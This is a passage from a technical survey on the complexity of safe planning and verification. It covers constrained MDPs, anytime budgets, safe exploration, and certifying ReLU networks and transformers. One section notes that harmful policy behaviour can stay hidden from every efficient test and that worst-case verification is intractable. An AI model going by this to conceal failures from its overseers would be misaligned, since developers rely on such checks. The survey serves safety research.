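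Their planner relies on at least one of the last L guesses being right, which is almost certain. It works even if beliefs still depend on the distant past. If the correct guess were known, planning could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. Since it isn't, the planner keeps the last L steps and a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. The proof strategy came largely from ChatGPT's output for a narrower class of sensors. For fixed ρ, the running time is again quasi-polynomial.

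The constants are explicit this time, but the planner is still impractical. With the cart's sensor, a horizon of 200 steps and a permitted loss of 0.1 in total reward, the window length L is 36. Two possible actions and two possible readings per step then give about 5 × 10^21 possible windows.

### Safety claims under partial observation

To claim that an agent is close to optimal, or that no policy could cause a certain kind of damage, a developer has to solve the planning problem or bound its answer. The claim must specify a finite horizon and a margin to avoid the undecidable cases. The developer also needs evidence about the sensor for every state, including rare ones, because observability and decodability depend on the worst case.

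Easy planning doesn't guarantee a safe result. A sensor that gives random readings of a two-state system is still 1/2-decodable, since a coin toss guesses the state correctly half the time. A planner can quickly find the best policy for a cart with this sensor, but the cart will either damage loads on wet floors or drive slowly everywhere.

Claims about a given policy's average performance are easier to support, because simulated runs are enough for a close estimate. Calculating the exact expected reward is harder. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports that this problem is PP-complete for policies with a short description, where PP is a class between NP and PSPACE. Proving that a fixed system never reaches a bad state can be PSPACE-hard.

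The agent's memory also affects what testing can cover. Golowich and colleagues' theorem shows that a good short-window policy exists, but a trained network with a longer memory may instead use a policy that reacts to something it observed thousands of steps earlier. If the sensor is observable, the developer can limit the agent to a window of recent observations with little loss of reward. Two histories that end in the same window then lead to the same action at a given step, so testers don't have to look for triggers from before the window.

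## Finding a policy that satisfies a safety constraint

Planning is easy when an agent sees the full state and the states are few enough to list, but a safety constraint can make it computationally hard, depending on the constraint's form. A limit on average cost adds almost no difficulty, while a budget that no run may exceed turns planning into a packing problem.

### Limits on average cost

Over several steps, a policy's average cost is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because the probabilities for successive steps multiply. The problem becomes simple if the unknowns are state-action frequencies instead. Let xₕ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Let μ(s) be the chance of starting in s, P(s′ | s, a) the transition probability, r the reward, c the cost and B the limit. The task is then to

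maximise Σ xₕ(s, a) r(s, a) over all steps, states and actions

subject to

- Σₐ x₁(s, a) = μ(s) for every state s,
- Σₐ xₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₕ(s, a) for every state s′ and every step h before the last, where the right-hand sum runs over s and a,
- Σ xₕ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ B, where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions,
- xₕ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The first two conditions ensure that some policy produces these frequencies. All the expressions are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time. The resulting policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability xₕ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of state s at that step. Each further limit on an average cost adds one inequality. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained MDPs is the standard reference for the method.

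For example, a policy might make a single decision between a safe action with reward 1 and cost 0 and a risky one with reward 3 and cost 1, with a limit of 0.5 on the average cost. The program maximises x(safe) + 3x(risky), where the two frequencies add up to 1 and x(risky) is at most 0.5. The best solution is to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 2. A deterministic policy has to choose the safe action, so its reward is only 1. The coin toss meets the limit only on average, since half of all runs have a cost of 1.

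### How much data an average limit requires

A developer who doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate them. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determined how many samples this takes with a simulator in which the developer can try any action in any state. They studied runs without a fixed end, in which a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon.

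The answer depends on how strictly the policy must meet the limit. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the limit by ε and earn up to ε less than the best policy that meets it. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, as many as learning without any constraint. Under strict feasibility, the policy may not exceed the limit at all, and the number rises to

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

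Here ζ, the Slater constant, is the distance between the limit and the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, requiring strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples by about 100 if ζ is 10, and by about 10,000 if ζ is 1. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the increase.

A choice between two actions shows where the factor 1/(ε²ζ²) comes from. The first action has a reward of 3 and an average cost at the limit. The second has a reward of 1 and an average cost ζ below the limit. A developer who knows the costs only to within Δ has to aim for a cost Δ below the limit, so the policy must take the second action with probability Δ/ζ. This lowers the average reward by 2Δ/ζ. To keep the loss below ε, the developer must estimate the costs to within εζ/2, and the number of samples needed grows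 with the inverse square of that error.

The algorithm also runs in polynomial time. It builds a model from the samples and subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost, which leaves a planning problem without a constraint. It then solves this problem over many rounds, raising λ when the resulting policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The final policy picks one of the policies from these rounds at random. In the first example, the agent takes the risky action when λ is below 2 and the safe one when λ is above 2, so the average over many rounds approaches the fair coin toss. For strict feasibility, the algorithm does the same with a slightly lower limit.

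A learner that has no simulator and must start every run from the beginning can manage with about as many samples as one that has a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds of SAH³/ε² for the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one, up to logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also gives a bound with the factor 1/(ε²ζ²), for strict limits on long-run averages. So limits on averages create no computational-statistical gap in environments with few states.

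### Budgets that no run may exceed

The first difficulty with an anytime constraint is that the agent has to remember how much of its budget it has used. Suppose the warehouse cart has an anytime budget of 1 for its three stretches of floor. The best policy drives fast until it has damaged the load once, then slows down on wet floor, and it earns about 5.83 on average. A cart that knows only its position and the condition of the floor ahead earns 5.5, because it can drive fast on wet floor at just one of the three positions, since any two stretches may both be wet.

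In other environments the loss is unlimited. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe one with two steps. The first step uses either the whole budget or none of it, depending on a coin toss. The second offers a reward of x, but taking it uses the whole budget. An agent that remembers how much the first step used takes the reward half the time and earns x/2 on average, while an agent that doesn't remember can never take it.

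McMahan and Zhu proved that the accumulated cost is all the agent needs to remember. They add it to the state and remove every action that could break the budget, which leaves an MDP without a constraint. If each action has a fixed cost, the best value from state s at step h with accumulated cost k is

Vₕ(s, k) = max [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′, k + c(s, a)) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions with k + c(s, a) ≤ B and the sum over the next states s′. Unlike with an average limit, randomising never helps, because every run of a randomised policy has to stay within the budget anyway. The agent can therefore always pick the most valuable of the actions it was randomising between.

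The remaining difficulty is the number of possible accumulated costs. In the knapsack problem, someone chooses items with given values and weights to maximise the total value without exceeding a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu express this as a problem with an anytime constraint, using an environment with a single state in which the agent decides at step i whether to take item i. Taking the item earns its value and incurs a cost equal to its weight. An optimal policy therefore solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

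Take three items with values 60, 100 and 120, weights 10, 20 and 30, and a budget of 50. All three together weigh 60, which is too much. The first item has the most value per unit of weight, but it isn't part of the best choice:

| Items taken | Total weight | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30 | 160 |
| 1 and 3 | 40 | 180 |
| 2 and 3 | 50 | 220 |

If 50 were only a limit on the average weight, the linear program would always take the first two items and take the third with probability 2/3. This earns 240 on average, but the weight exceeds 50 in two out of three runs.

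### When the numbers are short

With n items there are 2^n choices, but many of them can have the same weight. Before the third item in the example, the accumulated weight is 0, 10, 20 or 30, and the corresponding value is 0, 60, 100 or 160, respectively. Adding the third item when the accumulated weight is 20 gives the optimal value of 220. With 100 items, whole-number weights and a budget of 1,000, the agent only has to distinguish 1,001 accumulated weights instead of 2^100 choices.

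McMahan and Zhu prove in general that the planning time is proportional to the number of distinct accumulated costs. For a single budget and k-bit costs, that number is at most H·2^(k+1). Over H = 200 steps, this bound is about 26 million for 16-bit costs and about 7 × 10^21 for 64-bit costs. They note that the method is polynomial in practice because real computers store numbers with fixed precision, but they concede that it can still be far too slow.

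So the hard knapsack problems are those whose weights have many digits. If costs are fixed and the learner observes them exactly, two runs, one taking every item and one taking none, reveal all the values and weights, and the remaining difficulty is computational. This computational-statistical gap depends on exact observation. If each measurement had a random error of 1%, no realistic number of runs would determine the last digits of a long weight, so the learner would also lack the data to solve the exact problem.

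### Several budgets at once

With two budgets, finding even one policy that stays within both is NP-hard. For example, a cart has two batteries that hold 15 units of charge each, and its five steps need 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 units. Each step must draw on a single battery. If the cart always uses the fuller battery, it has 2 units left in each before the last step and gets stuck. The only solution is to use one battery for the first two steps and the other for the rest. Finding this solution means splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem called Partition.

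McMahan and Zhu conclude from this reduction that approximation is NP-hard too. If the cart gets a reward of 1 at the end of the run and nothing before, an algorithm that guarantees any positive fraction of the best value while staying within both budgets must find a valid split whenever one exists. This theorem doesn't apply to a single budget, and like the knapsack result it needs numbers with many digits.

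A direct reduction from 3-SAT shows that finding a policy that stays within every budget is hard even when all costs are 0 or 1, if the number of budgets can grow with the problem. The agent sets the variables of a formula one after another, and each clause has its own budget of 2. Every choice that makes one of the clause's literals false adds 1 to that clause's cost. A policy stays within all the budgets exactly when each of its runs satisfies the formula. Two runs are enough to learn all the costs, but unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a compliant policy whenever one exists. The problem remains hard if the policy may exceed each budget by less than 1, because all the costs are whole numbers.

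If the limits applied only to average costs, they would be trivial to meet. An agent that sets every variable by a coin toss makes an average of 1.5 of each clause's three literals false, which is below the budget of 2, but it exceeds each clause's budget with probability 1/8.

### What a slightly larger budget buys

For one budget, or a fixed number of them, allowing a small overshoot makes the problem tractable. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of some unit and solve the rounded problem. Suppose the three items weigh 10.37, 20.81 and 30.46. The second and third weigh 51.27 together, so the best choice within a budget of 50 is the first and third, with a value of 180. Rounded down to whole numbers, the second and third weigh 50 together, so the algorithm takes them for a value of 220 and exceeds the budget by 1.27. The overshoot is always less than the number of steps times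 the unit, which is 3 here.

Rounding costs to multiples of ε/H limits the overshoot to ε, and the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the true budget. If no single cost exceeds 1, a horizon of 100 and an overshoot of 0.1 require the algorithm to track about 100,000 rounded cost totals. Each additional budget multiplies that number by about 100,000, so two budgets produce about 10 billion combinations.

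On randomly generated knapsack problems, McMahan and Zhu's exact method already took about a minute at a horizon of 15. Their approximate method took 2 seconds at a horizon of 100, overshooting the constraint by at most 10%.

A developer who can't accept any overshoot can run the same algorithm with a smaller budget, so that the policy stays within the true budget even if it exceeds the smaller one. The policy's value then matches only the best value for the smaller budget, which may be much lower than the best value for the true budget. In the original example, reducing the budget from 50 to 49 lowers the best value from 220 to 180.

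### Policies without randomness or memory

Developers may not want a policy that acts randomly. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are more predictable, but requiring one makes the problem computationally hard even when the constraint only limits an average. Eugene Feinberg proved this in 2000 by a reduction involving Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network once. The knapsack environment is a simpler example. Nothing in it is random, so a deterministic policy has the same weight in every run, and a limit on the average weight is a limit on the actual weight. This rules out the linear program's solution with value 240, and finding the best deterministic policy means solving the knapsack problem.

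Ruling out policies with memory can have a similar effect. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a constraint between an average limit and an anytime budget. After every history that can occur, the expected future cost must stay below a limit that depends on the current state. An ordinary average limit applies only at the start of a run, so it allows a policy to enter situations where further damage is almost certain, as long as it does so rarely.

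Under this constraint, a policy that looks only at the current state can do worse than one with memory. Suppose the cart reaches the same wet stretch from one of two aisles, with equal probability. The limit on future damage is 0 at the first aisle and 1 at the second. Driving fast over the wet stretch earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, and nothing else earns reward or causes damage. Without memory of which aisle it came from, the cart must never drive fast there, so it earns nothing. With memory, it can drive fast only after the second aisle and earn 1/2 on average, before discounting.

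Gan and Mandal proved that finding a near-optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may exceed each safety limit by a small fixed amount. The developer has a complete model of the environment in this problem, so the difficulty isn't a lack of data. For policies with memory, they found a polynomial-time algorithm that produces a policy whose value is within any chosen ε of the best and which exceeds each limit by at most a chosen δ.

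The algorithm avoids listing the exponentially many possible histories. For each state, it computes approximately which pairs of future reward and future cost are achievable. During a run, the agent stores one such pair as its current target and needs no other record of its past. At each step, it computes action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state, which together achieve the current target.

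### Keeping the limit and giving up some reward

For a single constraint, McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a deterministic policy that satisfies the limit with no overshoot and whose reward is within ε of the best such policy's. It works for an average limit or an anytime budget, and it runs in polynomial time if the rewards are not too large.

The algorithm computes the lowest cost at which each value is achievable, instead of searching directly for the highest value within the budget. In the knapsack example, a value of 160 requires a weight of 30, 180 requires 40, 220 requires 50 and 280 requires 60. The highest value achievable within a budget of 50 is therefore 220. To save time, the algorithm rounds the values but keeps the costs exact, so rounding errors can reduce the reward but can't push the cost over the budget.

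In an environment with chance events, the agent tracks the value it still has to earn on average. It chooses an action and assigns a required value to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of these required values is at least the value it currently has to earn. Finding the lowest-cost assignment is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan solves it approximately by going through the next states one at a time and rounding the running total.

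The running time is proportional to H⁷S⁵A/ε³ when rewards are at most 1. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 10¹⁵, so the result mainly shows that polynomial time is possible. The result can't extend to two constraints in general, because finding even one deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

Many applications combine several kinds of constraint. A cart might have to stay within its battery charge in every run, keep its average damage within a limit, and finish late in at most 1% of runs. The last is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of exceeding a budget. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of such constraints. The policy it finds earns at least as much as the best policy that satisfies them all, but it may violate each constraint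 by up to ε. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid these violations in general.

This algorithm gives the agent an artificial budget to divide among the possible next states at every step. The tolerance ε matters most for chance constraints, because it applies to the probability as well as to the budget. A tolerance of 0.01 raises a 1% limit to 2%. For a limit of one in a million, ε has to be smaller than a millionth, and the running time grows with a power of 1/ε.

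### Guaranteeing a way back

An agent that is still learning about its environment may instead need a guarantee that it can always return to a safe place. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) expresses this with a recall signal that comes at a random time. The agent's belief gives the probability of each possible environment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, after the recall, some return policy brings the agent back to a safe place with probability at least δ under that belief.

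They proved that checking this condition is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT. In their construction, the way home passes through one room for each clause of a formula. Each room has three doors, one for each literal in the clause, and an agent that picks a door whose literal is false gets stuck. The agent considers all assignments equally likely. Some choice of doors has a nonzero chance of leading home exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

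That chance can be as small as 2^(−n) for n variables, so the proof doesn't show that it is hard to achieve a return probability such as 98%. A variant of the hidden-clause environment for fixed sequences of moves does. On the way home, the agent sets the variables one by one, and the door opens as soon as a choice satisfies the hidden clause. If the agent considers all clauses equally likely, Håstad's theorem implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish a return probability of 1 from one just above 7/8.

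Neither result is a computational-statistical gap, because the agent lacks data rather than computing time. If it knew the assignment or the hidden clause, it would find the way home immediately. But it can't collect the data without risking the trip that the constraint is meant to prevent.

Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that is easy to compute. They plan with the average transition probabilities under the belief and subtract a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of returning. The agent first finds the best return policy for this bound, then finds the best exploration policy by solving a linear program over state-action frequencies. The resulting policy is safe but may explore less than the original condition would permit.

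The exact condition is computationally hard, but the stricter condition improved exploration in a simulation with real terrain data from Mars. A rover explored an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares, and could descend steep slopes but not climb them. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater, and the uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell by 3,214. Entropy fell by 7,680 with a required return probability of 98%, and by 35,975 with one of 70%. Planning each step took about 6 seconds at the 98% level, compared with 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

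The table compares these constraints for environments with few states. "Rare events" are costs or transitions so improbable that a realistic sample would miss them.

| Constraint | Samples needed | Exact computation | Best approximation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, randomised policy | SAH³/ε² with a small overshoot, SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) without | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| Average cost, deterministic policy | Polynomial, with a small overshoot | NP-hard | For one limit: limit kept, value within ε of the best |
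| One anytime budget | Few, unless rare events matter | NP-hard, but polynomial for low-precision costs | Budget kept, value within ε of the best |
| Two or more anytime budgets, fixed number | Few, unless rare events matter | NP-hard, but polynomial for low-precision costs | Full value, each budget exceeded by at most ε |
| Anytime budgets that grow in number with the problem | Few, unless rare events matter | NP-hard even for costs of 0 and 1 | None in general, unless P = NP |
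| Chance constraint | Polynomial, with a small tolerance | NP-hard | Full value, budget and probability each exceeded by at most ε |
| Future cost after every history, policy without memory | Few, unless rare events matter | NP-hard | None for small fixed errors, unless P = NP |
| Future cost after every history, policy with memory | Few, unless rare events matter | Only approximate methods so far | Value within ε of the best, each limit exceeded by at most δ |
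| Way back during exploration | Not safely obtainable | NP-hard | A stricter condition, with no bound on the exploration lost |

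## Certifying a policy that is already in hand

In the constraint problems so far, the task is to find a policy. More often, a developer has already trained one and wants to know whether it is safe. A modest number of test runs gives a good estimate of its average behaviour, but proving that it is safe on every possible input can be computationally hard, even when the policy is small and the developer knows every detail of it.

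### What test runs can establish

Suppose each run of the warehouse cart has a cost between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over m independent runs lies within ε of the policy's true average cost, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

About 38,000 runs are enough for an error of 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the size of the policy, the number of states or the length of a run. It holds only if the developer chose the policy before collecting the runs. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates on the same test runs raises the number to about 72,500, by the union bound.

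Ruling out rare failures takes far more runs. A policy that fails with probability p in each run has probability (1 − p)^m of completing m runs without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure. At a minute per crossing, that would take a single cart almost six years. If one run fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

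Statistics determines how many test runs are needed. A policy that fails on average once in a million runs has more than a 5% chance of passing any test shorter than about three million runs, and no analysis of the results can change that. A faster computer helps only if it can simulate the runs. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) points out that the number of training samples needed to learn about a disaster also grows in inverse proportion to its probability.

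Both guarantees hold only for the distribution the developer tested. Suppose the cart fails only when ten stretches in a row are wet. If each stretch is wet with probability 1/4, this happens slightly less than once in a million runs of ten stretches. In a leakier warehouse, where half the stretches are wet, it happens about once in a thousand runs.

### A claim about every input

Unless test runs cover every possible sensor input, they can't prove that the cart never drives fast over a wet stretch. The developer therefore has to reason about the policy itself.

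A reduction from satisfiability shows how hard that can be. Given a formula with n variables, we can build a policy for a cart with n yes-or-no sensor signals. On wet floor, the policy treats the signals as truth values for the variables, drives fast if they satisfy the formula, and drives slowly otherwise. The policy's description is only slightly longer than the formula, and each decision takes one pass through the clauses.

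The seven-clause formula on a, b and c from the reduction for linear values has a single solution, in which all three variables are true. A cart built from it is unsafe on exactly one of the eight inputs. Adding the missing clause, "not a or not b or not c", makes the formula unsatisfiable and the cart safe on every input. Certifying any policy built this way means proving that its formula is unsatisfiable, so certification is coNP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can correctly decide the safety of every such policy. This conclusion doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

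One unsafe input refutes a safety claim, but no known proof method gives a short proof for every safe policy. If every unsatisfiable formula had a polynomial-length proof that a checker could confirm quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long proofs in resolution, a widely used proof method.

Random testing does much worse than reasoning here. With 200 variables and one satisfying assignment, the policy fails on one input in about 1.6 × 10^60. A tester who tried 10^18 random inputs per second for the age of the universe would have about a 1 in 4 × 10^24 chance of finding the failure. The guarantee from testing would still be correct, since the policy almost never fails on random inputs, but it gives no protection against someone who knows the failing input. Under cryptographic assumptions,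 harmful behaviour can stay hidden from every efficient test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a related result about filters on a language model's inputs.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the general limit for a verifier that sees only a policy's inputs and outputs. In the worst case, the verifier needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs, because the policy may fail on any untested input. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens.

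A verifier that can read the formula has more information to use, and satisfiability solvers can quickly solve many formulas with 200 variables. The coNP result concerns the worst case, as Großmann notes of all such results, so a particular system or property may still be easy to verify.

### Allowing a small failure rate

A developer might accept a tiny failure rate instead of none. Yao proves that verification remains coNP-complete for some nonzero tolerances, and concludes that verifying any sufficiently complex system is intractable at the 10^(−9) tolerance required in high-stakes applications.

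The proof doesn't support that conclusion. It uses the reduction above, with a policy that is safe exactly on the inputs that make an m-bit formula true. If the policy is unsafe anywhere, it fails on at least one of the 2^m inputs, so its failure rate is at least 2^(−m). The theorem covers tolerances below 2^(−m), which therefore allow no failures at all. If inputs have 30 bits or more, 2^(−m) is smaller than 10^(−9), so the theorem doesn't apply to that tolerance. With 29 bits or fewer it does apply, but then a computer can try all the inputs, since there are at most about 540 million.

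A small change to the construction extends the hardness to larger tolerances. Suppose the policy fails on a known block of inputs as large as the tolerance allows and, among the other inputs, on the satisfying assignments of a formula. Its failure rate then exceeds the tolerance exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But a single input out of 2^m can change the answer, and no developer needs that much precision. About 3 billion test runs are enough to distinguish a policy that never fails from one that fails more than once in a billion runs, however long the inputs are. That is a lot of testing, but it is a statistical requirement and doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the input.

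Yao assumes only that an architecture can produce any pattern of answers on any m chosen inputs, but the proof requires the right answer on all 2^m inputs. This gap is easy to close by assuming that the policies can evaluate any short formula, which is enough for the proof.

Another of Yao's theorems is false. It states that the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so a random choice of weights would almost never be safe. The argument is that some small change to a safe network always reduces its safety margin, but a reduced margin can still be large enough. For example, if fast driving requires a positive score for "drive fast", and a network's score is at most −1 on every permitted input, then all sufficiently small changes to the weights leave it safe. A further theorem extends the claim to nonzero tolerances, but its proof treats the policies that meet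 a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one, which is backwards. That theorem also conflicts with Yao's own simulation, in which 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 0.01.

### ReLU networks

Trained policies are usually neural networks rather than formulas, but a small network can evaluate a formula. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers properties made up of linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. For example, a developer might want to prove that an aircraft collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. The paper states that finding a violation of such a property is NP-complete,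 so proving that there is none is coNP-complete.

Their proof translates each clause into a ReLU expression. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 when at least one of the literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ is true, and 0 when all are false. The sum of these expressions equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. If a, b and c are all 1/2, every literal is 1/2 and every clause expression is 1, so this input "satisfies" all eight clauses on three variables, although no assignment of true and false does. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units let every value between 0 and 1 through. The theorem is still true. Katz and colleagues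 repaired this step in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange gave their own repair.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that a single layer of ReLUs is enough for hardness. In their construction, the network computes

N(x) = Σ [max(0, 1/2 − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σ max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where the first sum runs over the n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the second over the clauses. The first sum adds up the distances of the inputs from 1/2, so it reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second subtracts a penalty of 1 for each violated clause. The output is therefore n/2 exactly when the input is a satisfying assignment, and lower otherwise.

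The construction works without an exact tie. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds n/2 − 1. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves at least one clause violated. Moving the inputs back to their original values lowers the first sum by the total distance moved and reduces that clause's penalty by at most the same amount. A cart that drives fast on wet floor whenever N exceeds n/2 − 1/2 is therefore either safe by a clear margin or clearly unsafe, but it is still hard to tell which. With 200 variables and 850 clauses, its network has only 1,250 hidden units.

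Sälzer and Lange proved the same hardness result even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero), though their proof uses more layers.

They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that every violation has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate, but inputs are real numbers and might need too many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of units that are switched on. With this list fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds a violating input of bounded length if one exists for that list.

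Verification is tractable when a network has few ReLUs. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k possible lists of which ones are active, and a verifier can solve a linear program for each list. Twenty ReLUs give at most about a million programs. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300, which raises the limit to about 2 × 10^90, so a practical verifier has to rule out nearly all of the lists without checking each one.

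These theorems cover a single decision by a fixed network. A property of a whole run also depends on how the environment responds to each decision, which can make verification PSPACE-hard.

### Transformers and inputs of any length

A ReLU network reads a fixed number of inputs, while a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, reads a sequence of symbols. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with unique hard attention. At each position, a layer of an ordinary transformer takes a weighted average over many positions. With unique hard attention, the layer copies information only from the position with the highest score. The network accepts or rejects a sequence according to its output at the last position.

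If accepting a string represents unsafe behaviour, the transformer is safe when it accepts no strings. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether it accepts any string, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Such problems provably can't be solved in polynomial time, or even with polynomial memory, so unlike the hardness of verifying ReLU networks, this intractability doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

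The proof uses strings whose parts are numbered in order. With four-bit addresses, a string might begin "0000a#0001b#0010a#" and continue up to address 1111. At each "#", the transformer checks that the address is one higher than at the previous "#". It needs only a modest number of layers to check N-bit addresses, but a complete string has 2^N parts.

In a longer string, the addresses start again after the last one, and each pass through them forms a row. To compare a part with the one directly above it, the transformer finds the most recent earlier part with the same address. It can then check whether the rows correctly record a computer's 2^N memory cells at successive moments. The transformer accepts some string exactly when the computer's program eventually reaches its accepting state.

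The record can be very long. A program that counts from zero to the largest number that fits in 2^n bits takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. The corresponding transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, but it accepts only strings with at least that many symbols. For n = 10, the shortest accepted string has more than 10^308 symbols. One counterexample can quickly refute the safety of a ReLU network, but a counterexample for this transformer would be too long to write down.

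Real transformers have a limited context, which removes this difficulty. If inputs have at most L symbols, an unsafe input proves that the model is unsafe, and a checker can confirm it in time polynomial in L and the size of the network, so verifying safety is in coNP. It is still coNP-hard, because a transformer can check whether its input bits satisfy a formula. The exponential-memory result therefore applies to safety on inputs of every length, not to safety within a given context window.

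The same proof technique shows that deciding whether two transformers of this kind accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete. A developer who has vetted one model therefore has no efficient general method for proving that a compressed copy behaves identically. Deciding whether a single transformer accepts at least one string becomes easier if every layer looks only at earlier positions and resolves ties in favour of the leftmost. The problem is then solvable in nondeterministic exponential time.

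The lower bound holds even when all numbers in the network are fixed-precision integers. But Bergsträßer and colleagues don't prove it for the softmax attention used in ordinary language models, and they leave the corresponding questions about compact descriptions at fixed precision for future work. They cite a result by Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers without position encodings when precision is finite but unbounded.

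### Arbitrary programs and programs that change themselves

Verification is undecidable in general for programs with unlimited memory and running time. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, establishes that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases an argument about advanced AI on this theorem.

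For any program, we can build a policy that runs the program to the end and then drives a cart fast over wet floor. If a policy that never acts counts as safe, this one is unsafe exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can decide whether an arbitrary policy is safe.

A network of fixed size that reads a bounded input always finishes, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe. The problem becomes undecidable again only when a single guarantee must cover finite systems of every size. A developer certifying a particular system on particular hardware doesn't need such a guarantee.

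Gumbau Mezquita states that verification for fixed finite systems is PSPACE-hard in the worst case and that no subexponential method exists if P ≠ PSPACE. The second claim doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out a polynomial-time method but not one that runs in 2^(√n) time. Similarly, P ≠ NP doesn't rule out a 2^(√n)-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

The paper also proves that a verifier can be fooled if it judges a program only by its outputs on a finite set of inputs. This result doesn't cover verifiers that also read the program, though Gumbau Mezquita treats it as a limit on all verifiers because none can inspect infinitely many inputs. If the code ignores its input and always makes the cart drive slowly, for example, a verifier can prove with a short inspection that the cart is safe on every input.

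The last part of the argument is about programs that modify themselves. A fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and the question is whether the successor has the same safety status, safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves this undecidable under three conditions:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, not on how its code is written.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.
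- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

This proof is correct. It applies Rice's theorem to the property "the safety status survives the change".

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. That doesn't follow, because the theorem's hard cases include programs whose current safety is unknown. The paper's own example is a counterexample. It defines a program as safe if it gives an output for every input, and its rule produces a successor that gives no output except possibly on input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, and an algorithm can predict this correctly by always answering "unsafe".

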